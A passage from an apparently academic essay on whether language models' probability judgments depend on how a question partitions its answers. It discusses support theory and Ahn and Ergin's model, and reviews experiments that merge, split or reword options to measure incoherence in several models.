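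Steven Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that unpacking an event by naming unlikely or atypical examples could make it seem less probable. They recommended dropping the assumption that the parts together have at least as much support as the whole. Without that assumption, probabilities in support theory are still shares of support, but the theory no longer predicts whether merging two options will lower or raise their combined probability.

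Support theory predicts that $P(A,B)$ and $P(B,A)$ add up to 1 for every support function, because they are shares of the same total. In Li and colleagues' pairs of opposite statements, the first-token probabilities added up to well under 1, so something other than support must have affected them.

### Ahn and Ergin's model

Support theory was originally about judgments between two hypotheses. Ahn and Ergin extend it to partitions with any number of cells and derive it from people's choices instead of the probabilities they state. They start from lists that give an outcome for each contingency, as insurance policies do. One policy might charge the patient $500 for surgery, and another might charge $500 for a laminotomy (an operation on the spine) and $500 for any other surgery. The two policies provide the same cover, so standard decision theory treats them as one object, but a buyer who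 has never thought about laminotomies may pay more for the second.

The contingencies on a list form a partition $\pi$, and the model has a separate preference ordering for each partition. An ordering covers only bets that pay the same amount throughout each cell. A bet on Paris therefore has no place in the ordering for the country question, which cannot express it. Someone who compares two lists has read both, so the relevant partition is the coarsest one that draws every distinction in either list. The value of a bet $f$ is its expected utility, where each cell's probability $P_\pi(E)$ is again its share of the total weight under the support function $\nu$:

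$$V_\pi(f) = \sum_{E \in \pi} u\big(f(E)\big)\,P_\pi(E)$$

Here $f(E)$ is what the bet pays if $E$ happens, and $u$ is the utility of that payment.

Ahn and Ergin's axioms include the usual conditions for expected utility, applied within each partition. The person can rank any two bets, the ranking is transitive, and the person prefers some bets to others. Mixing two bets with the same third bet in a lottery doesn't change their ranking, and small enough changes in a lottery's odds don't reverse a strict preference. The ranking of prizes stays the same whichever event yields them. Together these conditions guarantee coherent probabilities on each question, so additivity can fail only when probabilities from different questions are combined.

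Two further axioms connect the partitions. Under the sure-thing principle, if two bets pay the same outside an event, their ranking does not depend on what those shared payments are. The shared payments determine how finely a list must divide the possibilities outside the event, so the ranking cannot depend on that division either. Someone who prefers a bet on Berlin to a bet on Paris when Lyon is a single item must still prefer it when the list divides Lyon into districts.

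Binary bet acyclicity rules out cycles of preference among bets that pay one prize if an event happens and another if it doesn't, provided each event in the cycle excludes the next. Ahn and Ergin show why this condition is needed with a person who considers four possibilities, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. The person gives "$a$ or $b$" a probability of 2/3 when the only other cell is "$c$ or $d$", but divides probability equally among the cells of every other partition. Those other partitions make "$a$ or $b$" as probable as $c$, $c$ as probable as $b$, and $b$ as probable as "$c$ or $d$". Acyclicity would then require "$a$ or $b$" to be as probable as "$c$ or $d$", but the person considers it twice as probable when comparing the two directly. This person satisfies the sure-thing principle, but no single set of weights can reproduce these probabilities.

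Ahn and Ergin prove that preferences satisfy all these axioms exactly when some utility function and some support function reproduce those preferences. If every event has some weight when a list includes it, then the ratio between the weights of any two events is unique, provided neither event is the whole set of possibilities. Choices therefore determine these weights up to a common scale. The theorem identifies which patterns of choice would be evidence for a support function and which would rule one out, but it doesn't establish that anyone's preferences satisfy the axioms.

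Suppose the weights in the birthplace example are $\nu(\text{Berlin}) = 0.40$, $\nu(\text{Paris}) = 0.35$, $\nu(\text{Lyon}) = 0.25$ and $\nu(\text{France}) = 0.45$. The weights on the city question add up to 1, so Paris and Lyon have a combined probability of 0.60. Germany has the same weight as Berlin, the only German city in the example, so the weights on the country question add up to 0.85. France's probability is therefore 0.45/0.85, or about 0.53. Germany's is about 0.47, higher than Berlin's 0.40 on the city question even though their weights are equal, because France has less weight as a single answer than Paris and Lyon have as two.

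### What a support function predicts

Dividing the probabilities of two cells in the same partition makes the total weight cancel:

$$\frac{P_\pi(E)}{P_\pi(F)} = \frac{\nu(E)}{\nu(F)}$$

The ratio is therefore the same in every partition that contains both cells. In the birthplace example, Berlin is 8/7 times as probable as Paris. Suppose a questioner now divides Lyon into its centre and its suburbs, with weights of 0.20 and 0.15. The total weight rises to 1.10, so Berlin's probability falls from 0.40 to 0.36 and Paris's from 0.35 to 0.32. Before rounding, their ratio is still 8/7.

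Coherent credences also keep ratios constant, so passing this test doesn't show that a model has partition-dependent credences. Failing it would count against both coherent credences and a support function. Some psychological models predict a failure. In *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, judged probability is a weighted average of the support for an event and an equal share. If the weights stay the same as the list grows, the equal shares shrink while the support for each event does not, and the ratios change slightly.

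Another prediction requires $\nu$ to be monotone, meaning that an event never has less weight than something it includes. A merged cell then never gets a lower probability than one of its members had before the merger. If $M$ is the merger of $A$ and $B$, and $R$ is the total weight of the other cells, then

$$\frac{\nu(M)}{\nu(M)+R} \;\geq\; \frac{\nu(A)}{\nu(A)+R} \;\geq\; \frac{\nu(A)}{\nu(A)+\nu(B)+R}$$

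The first step holds because $M$ has at least as much weight as $A$, and the second because adding $\nu(B)$ to the denominator cannot raise the fraction. In the birthplace example, France must have a weight of at least 0.35, the weight of Paris. It must therefore get at least 0.35/0.75, or about 0.47, on the country question.

The guitar case breaks this rule. The model gave "upper left" 0.98 when the options were separate, but it gave the merged option only 0.31 and "center" 0.69. A support function could reproduce these numbers only with an odd set of weights. If the weights of the three separate options add up to 1, "center" has at most 0.02, so the merged option has at most 0.02 × 0.31/0.69, or about 0.009, which is less than a hundredth of the weight of "upper left". A more plausible explanation is that the model misread the merged option, which has an "or" in it.

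Ahn and Ergin do not require $\nu$ to be monotone, because people also violate monotonicity. In an experiment by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people thought that seven-letter words ending in "ing" were more common than seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place, although the second group includes the first. They made this mistake because words ending in "ing" are easier to think of.

Without monotonicity, an experiment needs at least four basic options to test the theory. Three cities and the three pairs of cities have six weights, but only their ratios matter, which leaves five unknown numbers. The city question supplies two ratios, and each of the three ways of merging two cities supplies one more, so as long as no probability is zero, some support function will fit any answers the language model gives. With four cities, there are 13 unknown numbers and the partitions supply 22 ratios,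 so there may be no support function that fits.

A good fit on any single question would not support the theory, because the softmax formula already makes each option's probability its share of a total, with $e^{x_k/T}$ as the weight of option $k$. On the theory, an option also keeps the same relative weight when the rest of the list changes. A language model's architecture does not guarantee this, because the model computes every score from the whole prompt, including the other options.

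### What may lie behind the changing probabilities

In the birthplace example, the probability of France changes from 0.60 to 0.53, but the weights are the same on both questions. A person or model with a support function therefore bases its answers on stable weights, and anyone who knows those weights can predict its probabilities on new questions. Evidence that a model's probabilities depend on the partition is not evidence that the model only tends to spread numbers over lists.

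The weights may even conceal a coherent set of credences. One of Ahn and Ergin's examples is

$$\nu(E) = \alpha\,\mu(E) + (1-\alpha)$$

where $\mu$ is an ordinary set of additive probabilities and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Every event gets the same bonus, $1-\alpha$, just for being on the list. This would account for a pull towards equal shares like the one Fox and Clemen describe.

The birthplace weights fit this pattern. Paris and Lyon have a combined weight of 0.60 and France has a weight of 0.45, so the bonus would be 0.15. Subtracting it from each city's weight leaves 0.25 for Berlin, 0.20 for Paris and 0.10 for Lyon, which normalize to credences of about 0.45, 0.36 and 0.18. The underlying credence in France would be about 0.55. The city question raises it to 0.60 because the bonus is added for both Paris and Lyon, and the country question lowers it to 0.53 because the bonus is added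 once for each country.

This is the single-credence view with a simple bias. Because the bonus must be the same for all mergers, this version also makes a prediction that not every support function makes. "Berlin or Paris" should weigh 0.40 + 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.60, so its probability should be about 0.71 when Lyon is the only other option. If the model gives it 0.80, a defender of the single-credence view needs a different bias.

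Ahn and Ergin suggest another interpretation, based on what a person has in mind before reading the list. They call an event foreseen if mentioning it never changes the person's choices. The weights of foreseen events add up as probabilities do. An event is completely unforeseen if it contributes nothing until a list mentions it. If Lyon were completely unforeseen, France would weigh no more than Paris and get 0.47 on the country question. If all the cities were foreseen, France would get 0.60. The 0.53 in the example is between these values, as if the question about countries had brought Lyon only partly to mind.

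This lets researchers investigate credence gaps without looking inside the model. A figure of 0.60 on the country question would suggest that the model takes Lyon into account even though the question does not mention it. A figure of 0.47 would fit a gap, but also a model that has information about Lyon but doesn't use it.

Such weights are hard to measure in people, because people remember the options they have been given. Someone who has seen Lyon on a list will still have it in mind when answering the country question. An experimenter can move from coarser to finer questions with one person, or give different questions to different people and assume they are alike. Ahn and Ergin prove a separate theorem for questions that only become finer, which doesn't need binary bet acyclicity because there is only one route for comparing events. But if one step divides every cell at once, nothing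 connects the old weights to the new ones.

A researcher can ask a language model each question in a new conversation, and if the software carries no memory between conversations, the model has no record of the other questions. The same network can therefore answer about every partition, in any order and any number of times. The researcher can also recreate the human situation by asking about cities and then countries in one conversation. If France gets 0.53 in a new conversation but 0.60 after the questions about cities, the country question alone probably didn't lead the model to take Lyon into account. If France gets 0.53 both times, the way the options on the page divide the probability is a more likely cause of the discrepancy.

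### Whether partition-dependent credences can be rational

People and models may have partition-dependent credences without being entitled to them. Most decision theorists regard such credences as a mistake, but philosophers have defended some kinds of shift in credence when the partition changes.

Clarke's defence, in *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)* (2013), starts from the claim that believing something means having credence 1 in it, relative to the alternatives one is taking seriously at the time. Suppose a woman has left her car outside her house and plans to drive to dinner, without considering theft. When an insurance agent asks about theft, she starts to take that possibility seriously, and her credence that the car is outside drops below 1. On this account, people can be certain of many everyday things and rely on what follows from them. They don't have to bet their houses on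 these things, because being offered such a bet makes them take further alternatives seriously.

A critic can reply that the woman had a credence of 0.999 all along and ignored the small risk while she planned her evening. This explains her behaviour without supposing that she changed her opinion with no new evidence. A defender of Clarke can answer that the supposed 0.999 did not affect her planning, so there is little reason to call it her real degree of belief.

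Even if Clarke is right about the car, his argument does not justify every kind of partition dependence. In his cases, a person can stop considering some alternatives, whereas the country question covers all the same possibilities as the city question. He could defend a lower credence in France if the person had stopped taking Lyon seriously. If Paris and Berlin then kept their ratio, France would get 0.47. But his argument would not justify moving from 0.60 to 0.53 if the person still took all three cities seriously.

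A different argument starts from the principle of indifference, which tells people to give equal probabilities to possibilities when they have no reason to favour any of them. But the possibilities can be partitioned in many ways. Someone who knows nothing about the author would give France 2/3 on the city question and 1/2 on the country question. The eighteenth-century mathematician Jean d'Alembert made an error of this kind when he calculated the chance of at least one head in two tosses of a coin. He counted three cases (heads on the first toss, heads only on the second, and no heads) and got 2/3. The correct answer is 3/4, because heads on the first toss covers two of the four equally likely sequences. If no partition is better than the others, the principle can only give probabilities relative to a partition.

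The best reply is that there is often a reason to prefer one division. If a coin is fair, the four sequences are equally likely, however someone groups the outcomes. Where no such reason exists, the person can give a range instead of a single number, and say that the probability of France is between 1/2 and 2/3. This is sensible but may be hard to do, since *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that untrained people's lower and upper estimates also depended on the partition. The argument from ignorance is also weaker when a model was trained on a lot of text about the author.

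Growing awareness is a better example of a rational change. Suppose someone has considered only Berlin and Paris, with credences of 0.53 and 0.47, and then discovers that Lyon is possible. Under Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø's rule of reverse Bayesianism, the person lowers both credences to accommodate Lyon but keeps the ratio between them. If Lyon gets 0.25, Berlin falls to 0.40 and Paris to 0.35, and the credence in France rises from 0.47 to 0.60. The change seems reasonable, even though the person has learned nothing else about the author.

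However, this kind of change goes in only one direction. A person who has discovered Lyon should give France 0.60 on both questions from then on. A model that knows about Lyon in every conversation, but gives France less when nobody mentions it, has not become less aware between conversations. It may give the lower number because it doesn't think of Lyon at the time, but failing to use information it has does not justify that number.

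The list of options can be evidence. If a quiz offers Paris, Lyon, Nice and Berlin, the choice of options may suggest that its author had a French writer in mind. A model that becomes more confident that the answer is a French city is then learning from evidence, which does not show that its credence depends on the partition itself. Experimenters can reduce this problem by telling the model that a computer chose the grouping at random.

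The main argument against partition dependence is that it leads to guaranteed losses, like the bookmaker's in the guitar example. If a woman has the birthplace weights, a trader can ask her the country question and buy a ticket from her for 0.53 that pays 1 if the author was born in France. The trader can then ask the city question and sell her two tickets, one on Paris and one on Lyon, for a total of 0.60. Those tickets pay her exactly what she owes on the France ticket, so she loses 0.07 wherever the author was born.

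Ahn and Ergin prove a more general result, that people who satisfy the standard axioms within each partition can avoid all cycles of preference only if their probabilities do not depend on the partition. The same woman illustrates this if she values money in proportion to its amount. She prefers a certain 0.57 to a ticket on France, which is worth 0.53 to her under the country question. She prefers a ticket that pays 1 for Paris and 0.99 for Lyon to the certain 0.57, because describing that ticket means naming both cities, which makes it worth almost 0.60 to her. But she also prefers the ticket on France to the ticket on the two cities, because it pays at least as much in every case. If she pays a little for each exchange, she can end up with the ticket she started with and less money.

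In her defence, the trader's scheme works only if the trader asks about France before mentioning the cities. If the cities come first, she has both in mind when asked about France and will not sell that ticket for less than 0.60. The trader made money because she had not yet thought of everything the trader had, which may be bad luck rather than a fault in her reasoning. The argument also assumes that people act on the probabilities they state, but Ding and Feldman's participants did not change their choices with the wording of the bet.

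The same defence does not work for a language model, because the trader can start a new conversation at any time and use either order. A defender could instead treat each conversation as a separate bettor. Two people with different but coherent credences can together lose money to someone who trades with both, without either being irrational. But a company that uses one model for both conversations pays both sets of losses. The defender would also have to give up the idea that the model has a credence in France, and speak only of its credence in a particular conversation.

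## Experiments that regroup or split the answers

If language models have partition-dependent credences, researchers should be able to detect them by changing how a question divides a fixed set of possibilities. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 to judge the probability of events such as a rainy day, a cold day and a "rainy or cold" day. The models' answers violated the laws of probability in much the same ways as people's do, though the larger models' violations were smaller.

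Experiments from 2026 use newer models and estimate how much of the failure is noise.

### Merging the options of a question

Noh and colleagues, who devised the guitar question, took 1,050 questions about images from seven benchmarks, each with three to six options. They put most of these questions to each model in eight forms. Three kept the original options in different orders, two merged a random pair of options into "X or Y", one split all the options into random groups, one left out an option, and one added an option from a different question. For example, a question about the number of curtains in a picture had the options 2, 0, 3 and 1, and one merged version offered 3, "2 or 1" and 0. The merges and splits produced 3,427 merged options.

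The researchers' main measure is the partition violation. Let $P(\omega)$ be the probability of an original option $\omega$, averaged over the three orders, and let $p_f(B)$ be the probability of option $B$ on the regrouped question $f$, where $B$ may contain several original options. Then

$$V(f) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{B}\Big|\,p_f(B) - \sum_{\omega \in B} P(\omega)\Big|$$

The violation is the amount of probability that would have to move between options for the two answers to agree. If a model gives France 0.53 where its answers about cities imply 0.60, then Germany is 0.07 too high and the violation is 0.07. In the guitar case, the violation is at least 0.67.

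The average violation was 14.8 percentage points for d3-lite, the smallest model (0.85 billion parameters). The order of the options accounts for little of this, since an answer to a single order differed from the three-order average by only 3.3 points. Most of the violation was in one direction, with merged options falling short by 11.5 points on average. In 31% of cases, the merged option got at least 5 points less than its most probable member. Not knowing the answer doesn't explain the shortfall, which was 11.0 points on questions that d3-lite had originally answered correctly and 12.2 on the others.

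Larger models did better, but not steadily. The shortfall was about 9 points at 2.2, 4.5 and 8.4 billion parameters and 5.4 points at 26 billion. The partition violation stayed between 14 and 17 points up to 8.4 billion parameters, then dropped to 10.2.

Ordinary fine-tuning on 2,310 other questions with their correct answers raised d3-lite's accuracy from 60.8% to 66.6%, but it also increased the shortfall to 12.3 points and the violation to 19.3. Such training raises the probability of the right option on each question separately, without connecting a question to its regrouped versions. The model becomes more confident everywhere, so when it doesn't pick a merged option, it gives that option almost no probability. Changing the temperature barely helped (14.6 points).

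### Training a model to add up

Noh and colleagues then trained the models on regrouped questions, with a method they call CORE. It works as follows:

1. A frozen copy of the original model answers a training question with its options in two orders, and the software averages the two answers.
2. The software mixes this average with the correct answer, in proportions of 70% to 30%. The result is one target distribution over the original options.
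3. It asks the model in training the same question in both orders and in two regrouped forms. The target for a merged option is the sum of its members' targets. If an option is missing, the others keep their ratios, and a borrowed option gets almost nothing.
4. For each form, the software draws 16 options at random according to the model's own probabilities. It scores each one by the logarithm of its target probability divided by the probability the model gave it.
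5. It adjusts a small set of added weights so that options with above-average scores become more likely.

Suppose the birthplace example is a training question and the correct answer is Paris. The model originally gave Berlin 0.40, Paris 0.35 and Lyon 0.25, and the targets are about 0.285, 0.535 and 0.18, so the target for "Paris or Lyon" is 0.715. If the model gives that option 0.40 and Berlin 0.60, the merged option's score is $\ln(0.715/0.40)$, or 0.58, and Berlin's is −0.74. Training therefore moves probability from Berlin to the merged option. The expected score is highest when the model's answer equals the target.

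On d3-lite, this reduced the partition violation from 14.8 to 5.8 points, of which order effects account for about 2.4, and raised accuracy to 67.1%. When the researchers calculated the distance to the target exactly instead of sampling in the fourth step, they got the same violation, so the reduction comes from the shared target. The violation also fell from 14–15 points to about 7 for "either", "one of" and "any of", none of which appeared in training. It fell less for options joined by a slash, from 17.9 to 11.7.

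The trained model sometimes gives a combined answer more probability than its parts have in total. On a question about a graph, it gave "1.0 or 0.002" a probability of 0.72, although the two values totaled only 0.16 when listed separately. Its probabilities can also be coherent but wrong. Asked how many televisions hang on a wall, it gave "1" a probability of 0.93 and "1 or 3" a probability of 0.94, but the only television in the picture stands on a cabinet.

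In one variation the researchers left out the correct answers, so the training target consisted only of d3-lite's own earlier probabilities. The violation fell to 5.5 points. On the single-credence view, this happened because d3-lite already had a usable opinion but had failed to apply it to merged options. But the training may have created a new connection between the answers about separate options and those about merged ones. It also used the answers about separate options as the standard, and coherence alone can't establish which of two conflicting answers should be the standard.

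### Ten questions about one case

Li and colleagues compared separate questions about the same case instead of using merged lists. Their cases were 100 pairs of sentences and 60 medical research questions. In each pair, the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). For each medical question, the evidence supports "yes", supports "no" or is inconclusive. Every question about a case began with a paragraph that defined the three labels and stated that exactly one applied.

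For each of the three labels, the researchers asked the model whether the label was correct, whether it was not correct, and whether either of the other two was correct. In a tenth question, they asked the model to choose among all three. Let $s$, $n$ and $d$ be the probabilities of "yes" to the three yes/no questions about a label, in that order. Coherence requires $s + n = 1$ and $s + d = 1$ for each label, and the values of $s$ for the three labels must add up to 1.

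The researchers calculated Jev's noise floor, the violation that run-to-run variation alone would produce, from the values of $s + n$ in two runs. They divided the absolute difference between the two values by $\sqrt{2}$, because the difference between two equally noisy numbers varies $\sqrt{2}$ times as much as either number. The average noise floor was 0.013. The table gives the actual violations for Jev and two readouts of Qwen3.8-27B on 480 pairs of opposite statements.

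| Readout | Average distance of $s + n$ from 1 | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, first token | 0.293 | 196 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated number | 0.122 | 10 | 47 |

Qwen's first-token probabilities averaged 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and 0.42 for "the label is not entailment", which add up to 0.53 instead of 1. Partition dependence can't explain the shortfall, because the two statements divide the possibilities in the same way. The low probabilities also don't look like a settled opinion about the cases, since the same model's answers leaned towards "yes" when it had to state a number.

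The sum of Jev's three single-label probabilities averaged 1.14, and in 159 of the 160 cases it was above 1. Support theory predicts a sum above 1 when people judge each of three possibilities separately. Qwen's first-token probabilities added up to only 0.71. They leaned towards "no" on every kind of yes/no question, which is enough to produce the low total.

According to support theory, unpacking "not entailment" into "neutral or contradiction" should also make it seem more probable. Both models instead gave "neutral or contradiction" a lower probability, by about 0.05 (Jev) or 0.06 (Qwen, first token). However, the prediction may not apply here, because the opening paragraph had already named every label. Jev's answers also hardly changed when the researchers sent all ten questions in one request, but little follows from this, for the same reason.

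Jev's violations were larger when it was unsure. The average distance of $s + n$ from 1 was 0.142 when $s$ was close to one half and 0.018 when $s$ was close to 0 or 1. In Qwen's first-token readout, the distance was no smaller when $s$ was close to 0 or 1. Like Jev's answers, people's probability judgments depend less on the partition when they know more about the subject.

The experiment's weak point is its wording. Jev's answers to "not X" and to "either of the other two" differed by 0.060 on average, although both phrases describe the same event. That difference is almost as large as the whole negation violation. Li and colleagues did not include a control that rephrased a question without changing its logical form. They mention an earlier audit of Jev in which a paraphrase changed the answers as much as a negation did.

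### Splitting an event by a hidden cause

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, put a harder version of the test to seven recent models, among them some of the strongest on the market. In one question, several sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the model has to judge which from its record of past reports. The event "the plant closes" then splits into two parts, one where a certain newspaper is careful and one where it is careless. The law of total probability requires the whole to equal the sum of the parts:

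$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

Here $X$ is the event and $z$ runs over the possible states of the hidden factor. In the textile example, the correct probability that the newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the plant's overall probability of closing is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, so the model could not adjust one answer to fit another. The residual is the gap between the direct answer and the total $D$ that the model's other answers imply, measured in log-odds:

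$$r = \ln\frac{P(X)}{1-P(X)} - \ln\frac{D}{1-D}$$

If a model gives 0.35 directly but its other answers imply 0.307, the residual is about 0.20. Near one half, a residual of 0.1 corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points.

A residual can arise because the model's answers vary with the wording or because its judgments really don't fit together. To separate the two, Potash asked some questions in three wordings ("What is the probability that...", "How likely is it that..." and "Estimate the probability that..."). Let $\bar r_i$ be the average residual of question $i$ over the wordings, and $\sigma^2$ the variance between wordings, averaged over all $m$ questions. Averaging three wordings still leaves a third of the noise variance, which the formula subtracts:

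$$\text{persistent residual} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \bar r_i^{\,2} - \frac{\sigma^2}{3}}$$

Suppose one question has residuals of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and another has 0.3, 0 and −0.3. The averages are 0.3 and 0, and their mean square is 0.045. The variances are 0.04 and 0.09, so their mean, $\sigma^2$, is 0.065. Dividing $\sigma^2$ by the three residuals per question gives about 0.022. The persistent residual is the square root of 0.045 − 0.022, or about 0.15. If the subtraction gives a negative number, Potash sets the result to zero.

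| Model | Average gap (percentage points) | Average residual | Persistent residual (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2.1 | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.0 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5 | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 4.9 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) |
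| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.1 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) |

DeepSeek's persistent residual can be larger than its average residual because the last two columns come from different sets of questions and squaring gives large residuals extra weight. DeepSeek was nearly exact on most questions and far off on a few. Gemini and GLM had the same average residual, but GLM's changed sign with the wording, so averaging several phrasings would remove much of it. Gemini's mostly persisted across wordings. The intervals are wide because they are based on only 83 comparisons.

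All seven models were nearly coherent when the text stated every probability and the problem was simple. They were less coherent when the text used verbal descriptions such as "most sources are careful" and the claims were true only if several linked statements were true. On these problems, Haiku's average residual reached 0.80. Longer reasoning didn't help. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 reasoning tokens per answer and DeepSeek about 16,900. When rewording made a model reason for longer, its residual was no smaller.

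The direction of the residuals differed between models. People usually give an event a higher probability when its parts are named. If the models did the same, each model's direct answers should have been lower than the totals from the parts. Gemini's direct answers were lower on average, but Haiku's and DeepSeek's were higher.

Questions with larger residuals also tended to have less accurate direct answers, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62 within each model. Where the residual exceeded 0.5, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as where it was below 0.1. This is partly arithmetic, since two different values for one probability can't both be right. A large residual can therefore be a warning of error, but it doesn't show which value is more accurate. In such cases, the less accurate value was usually the direct answer for Gemini and the total for Haiku and DeepSeek.

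### How well a support function fits

None of these researchers tested Ahn and Ergin's model of fixed weights. Comparing their numbers with that model is an interpretation, and they did not draw these conclusions themselves.

A support function keeps the ratio between two options constant when the rest of the list changes. Noh and colleagues dropped an option or added an irrelevant one, then measured how far the other options moved relative to one another. The table compares this shift with the effect of reordering the options, in percentage points.

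| Model | Reordering | Adding an option | Dropping an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| d3-lite (0.85 billion) | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| d3-nano (2.2 billion) | 6.2 | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| d3-mini (4.5 billion) | 6.0 | 5.8 | 14.0 |
| d3-flash (8.4 billion) | 5.9 | 6.7 | 12.2 |
| d3 (26 billion) | 6.3 | 5.7 | 9.9 |

For d3-lite the prediction holds fairly well, because dropping an option disturbed the ratios little more than reordering did. In d3-mini and d3-flash, dropping an option disturbed the ratios about twice as much. The fit for d3-lite is weaker than this suggests, because dropping an option still moved the others by 5.5 points when the researchers sorted the options alphabetically to remove the effect of reordering.

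Part of this may be an artefact of rescaling. Suppose a model gives three options 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, and the first is removed. Rescaling turns the other two into 0.67 and 0.33, so a change of 0.01 in either original number would greatly change the result. Reporting separate results for removing the most likely option and removing an unlikely one would show how much this matters.

The merged options are a more serious problem. With monotone weights, a merged option can't get less than any of its members did, but 31% of d3-lite's merged options got at least 5 points less than one of their members had. This rules out monotone weights, including the version with coherent credences and an equal bonus for every item.

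A pull towards equal shares doesn't explain the shortfall either. Merging two of four options lowers their combined equal share from 1/2 to 1/3, or by 16.7 points. To lose 11.5 points this way, a model would have to base about 70% of its answer on equal shares, and then no option out of four could get more than 0.48, but d3-lite's favourite option averaged 0.64.

Noh and colleagues looked for a rule to predict a merged option's weight from the weights of its members. Coherence requires the merged weight to equal their sum, but the sum was the worst of the four rules they tried at all four model sizes they compared. For d3-lite, the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two weights) did best. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.7, compared with 3.1 for the sum. In the larger models an average still did best, but its predictions were off by a factor of about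 2.5.

The geometric mean has a simple interpretation in terms of the softmax formula. At a temperature of 1, an option with score $x$ has weight $e^x$, and

$$\sqrt{e^{x_A}\,e^{x_B}} = e^{(x_A + x_B)/2}$$

The merged option's score is roughly the average of its members' scores. In the birthplace example, "Paris or Lyon" would have a weight of $\sqrt{0.35 \times 0.25}$, or 0.30, and a probability of about 0.43 against Berlin. The model would pick Berlin, although it gives the two French cities a total of 0.60 when they are listed separately. Perhaps d3-lite rates how well an option's text matches the picture, and a half-right text gets a middling rating.

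Ahn and Ergin's model allows weights like these because it does not require monotonicity. But such a weight belongs to a piece of text more than to an event, so it is hard to call it a credence. The same experiment could provide a stricter test. When two of four options merge, the ratio between the other two must stay the same on any support function.

Jev fits better. On average, its probabilities were 0.047 too high for single labels and 0.043 too low for "either of the other two", so the two added up to almost exactly 1, as shares of one total must. In individual cases, the sum still differed from 1 by 0.054 on average.

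### Odd options, changed tasks and small models

"2 or 1" looks out of place in a list of single numbers, and a model may give it less probability for that reason alone. Noh and colleagues found signs of this in Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that writes its answers out. When told to copy one option exactly, it gave the permitted options a total of 93% of its probability on the original questions, 64% after two options were merged and 44% after the whole list was split. It often wrote only part of an option, such as "8" when the option was "5 or 8". Someone who answers "8" also accepts "5 or 8". Hofweber and colleagues' definition of credence adds up all the ways of assenting, so it would count that answer in favour of the merged option and remove some of the shortfall.

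Oddness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The base model's violation was about the same for "either" and "one of" as for a plain "or". Splitting the whole list often leaves no ordinary option for a merged one to stand out against, yet it gave d3-lite a slightly larger violation than merging one pair (16.4 points against 14.0).

A cleaner approach is to give the merged option its own name, like "France" in the country question. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) did this with 2,500 short texts, such as customer requests that belong to one of 150 types in ten broad domains. It compared the probability of each domain with the sum of the probabilities of the types within it. On the same scale as the partition violation, the two differed by 22 to 35 points for Jev, depending on the dataset, and by 42 to 69 for Laya, an open model with about 421 million parameters.

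These violations are larger than those of the vision models, and no option contains an "or". But the two questions differed in more than their partition. One list had ten items and the other 150, the instructions differed, and a model may not take a domain's name to cover exactly the types Joy assigned to it. Laya's software also uses a different temperature for long lists than for short ones, which changes the ratios between options regardless of what the model has learned. Joy therefore treats the results as facts about the two systems in use, not about their beliefs.

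Joy compared the accuracy of classifying a request either directly or by multiplying the probability of each domain by the probability of each type within it. For the customer requests, the second method lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3. So when the coarse and fine questions give conflicting answers, neither is generally the better guide to what a model knows.

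Listing options may also change the task, because the model has to compare them instead of judging one claim. Jev's developer warns that the probability in a choice question is relative to the options, while a yes/no probability is absolute. In Li and colleagues' data, the two formats' probabilities for the same label differed by 0.09, and rescaling the yes/no answers to add up to 1 did not bring them closer. Noh and colleagues asked d3-lite a separate yes/no question about each option, including the merged ones. The partition violation fell only from 14.8 to 11.6 points, so competition within the list causes at most a small part of it.

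Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, divided a share's next-day return into four ranges. Without showing a list of answers, they asked 15 models, in separate conversations, for the probability of every range and every combination of ranges, 14 events in total. They measured incoherence as the profit a trader could guarantee per unit staked, which equals the smallest amount by which each answer must be allowed to change to make the whole set coherent. This averaged about 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and about 20 for Mistral Small 3.2.

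Models differed a hundredfold on identical questions, so no single figure describes language models in general. The errors also do not all go in the same direction. In one set of answers, two neighbouring ranges got 0.40 and 0.38, and the range covering both got 0.82, which is more than their sum. The task may have made coherence easy, since each prompt contained the share's last 60 daily returns and a model could base its answers on how often each range had occurred. GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the prompt added the company's name, and much less when it added a news headline.

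The largest gap in the evidence is that none of these studies merged the options of a multiple-choice question for a frontier model. The clearest violations come from models with at most 27 billion parameters or from Jev, a specialised product of unknown size, while the best models in Potash's experiment were within two percentage points of coherence. Frontier models may therefore show nothing like the 11.5-point shortfall.

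An older result gives some reason to expect one. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, asked GPT-5 for the probabilities of events in the 2020 American election, such as "Trump wins Nevada or Biden wins Georgia". Its probabilities for an event and its negation added up to almost exactly 1, but it sometimes gave "A or B" a lower probability than the more likely of the two. But the researchers had told GPT-5 to answer as people of a given age, sex, education and region, so the error may come from how it represents those people.

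## Experiments that rephrase the question and keep the answers fixed

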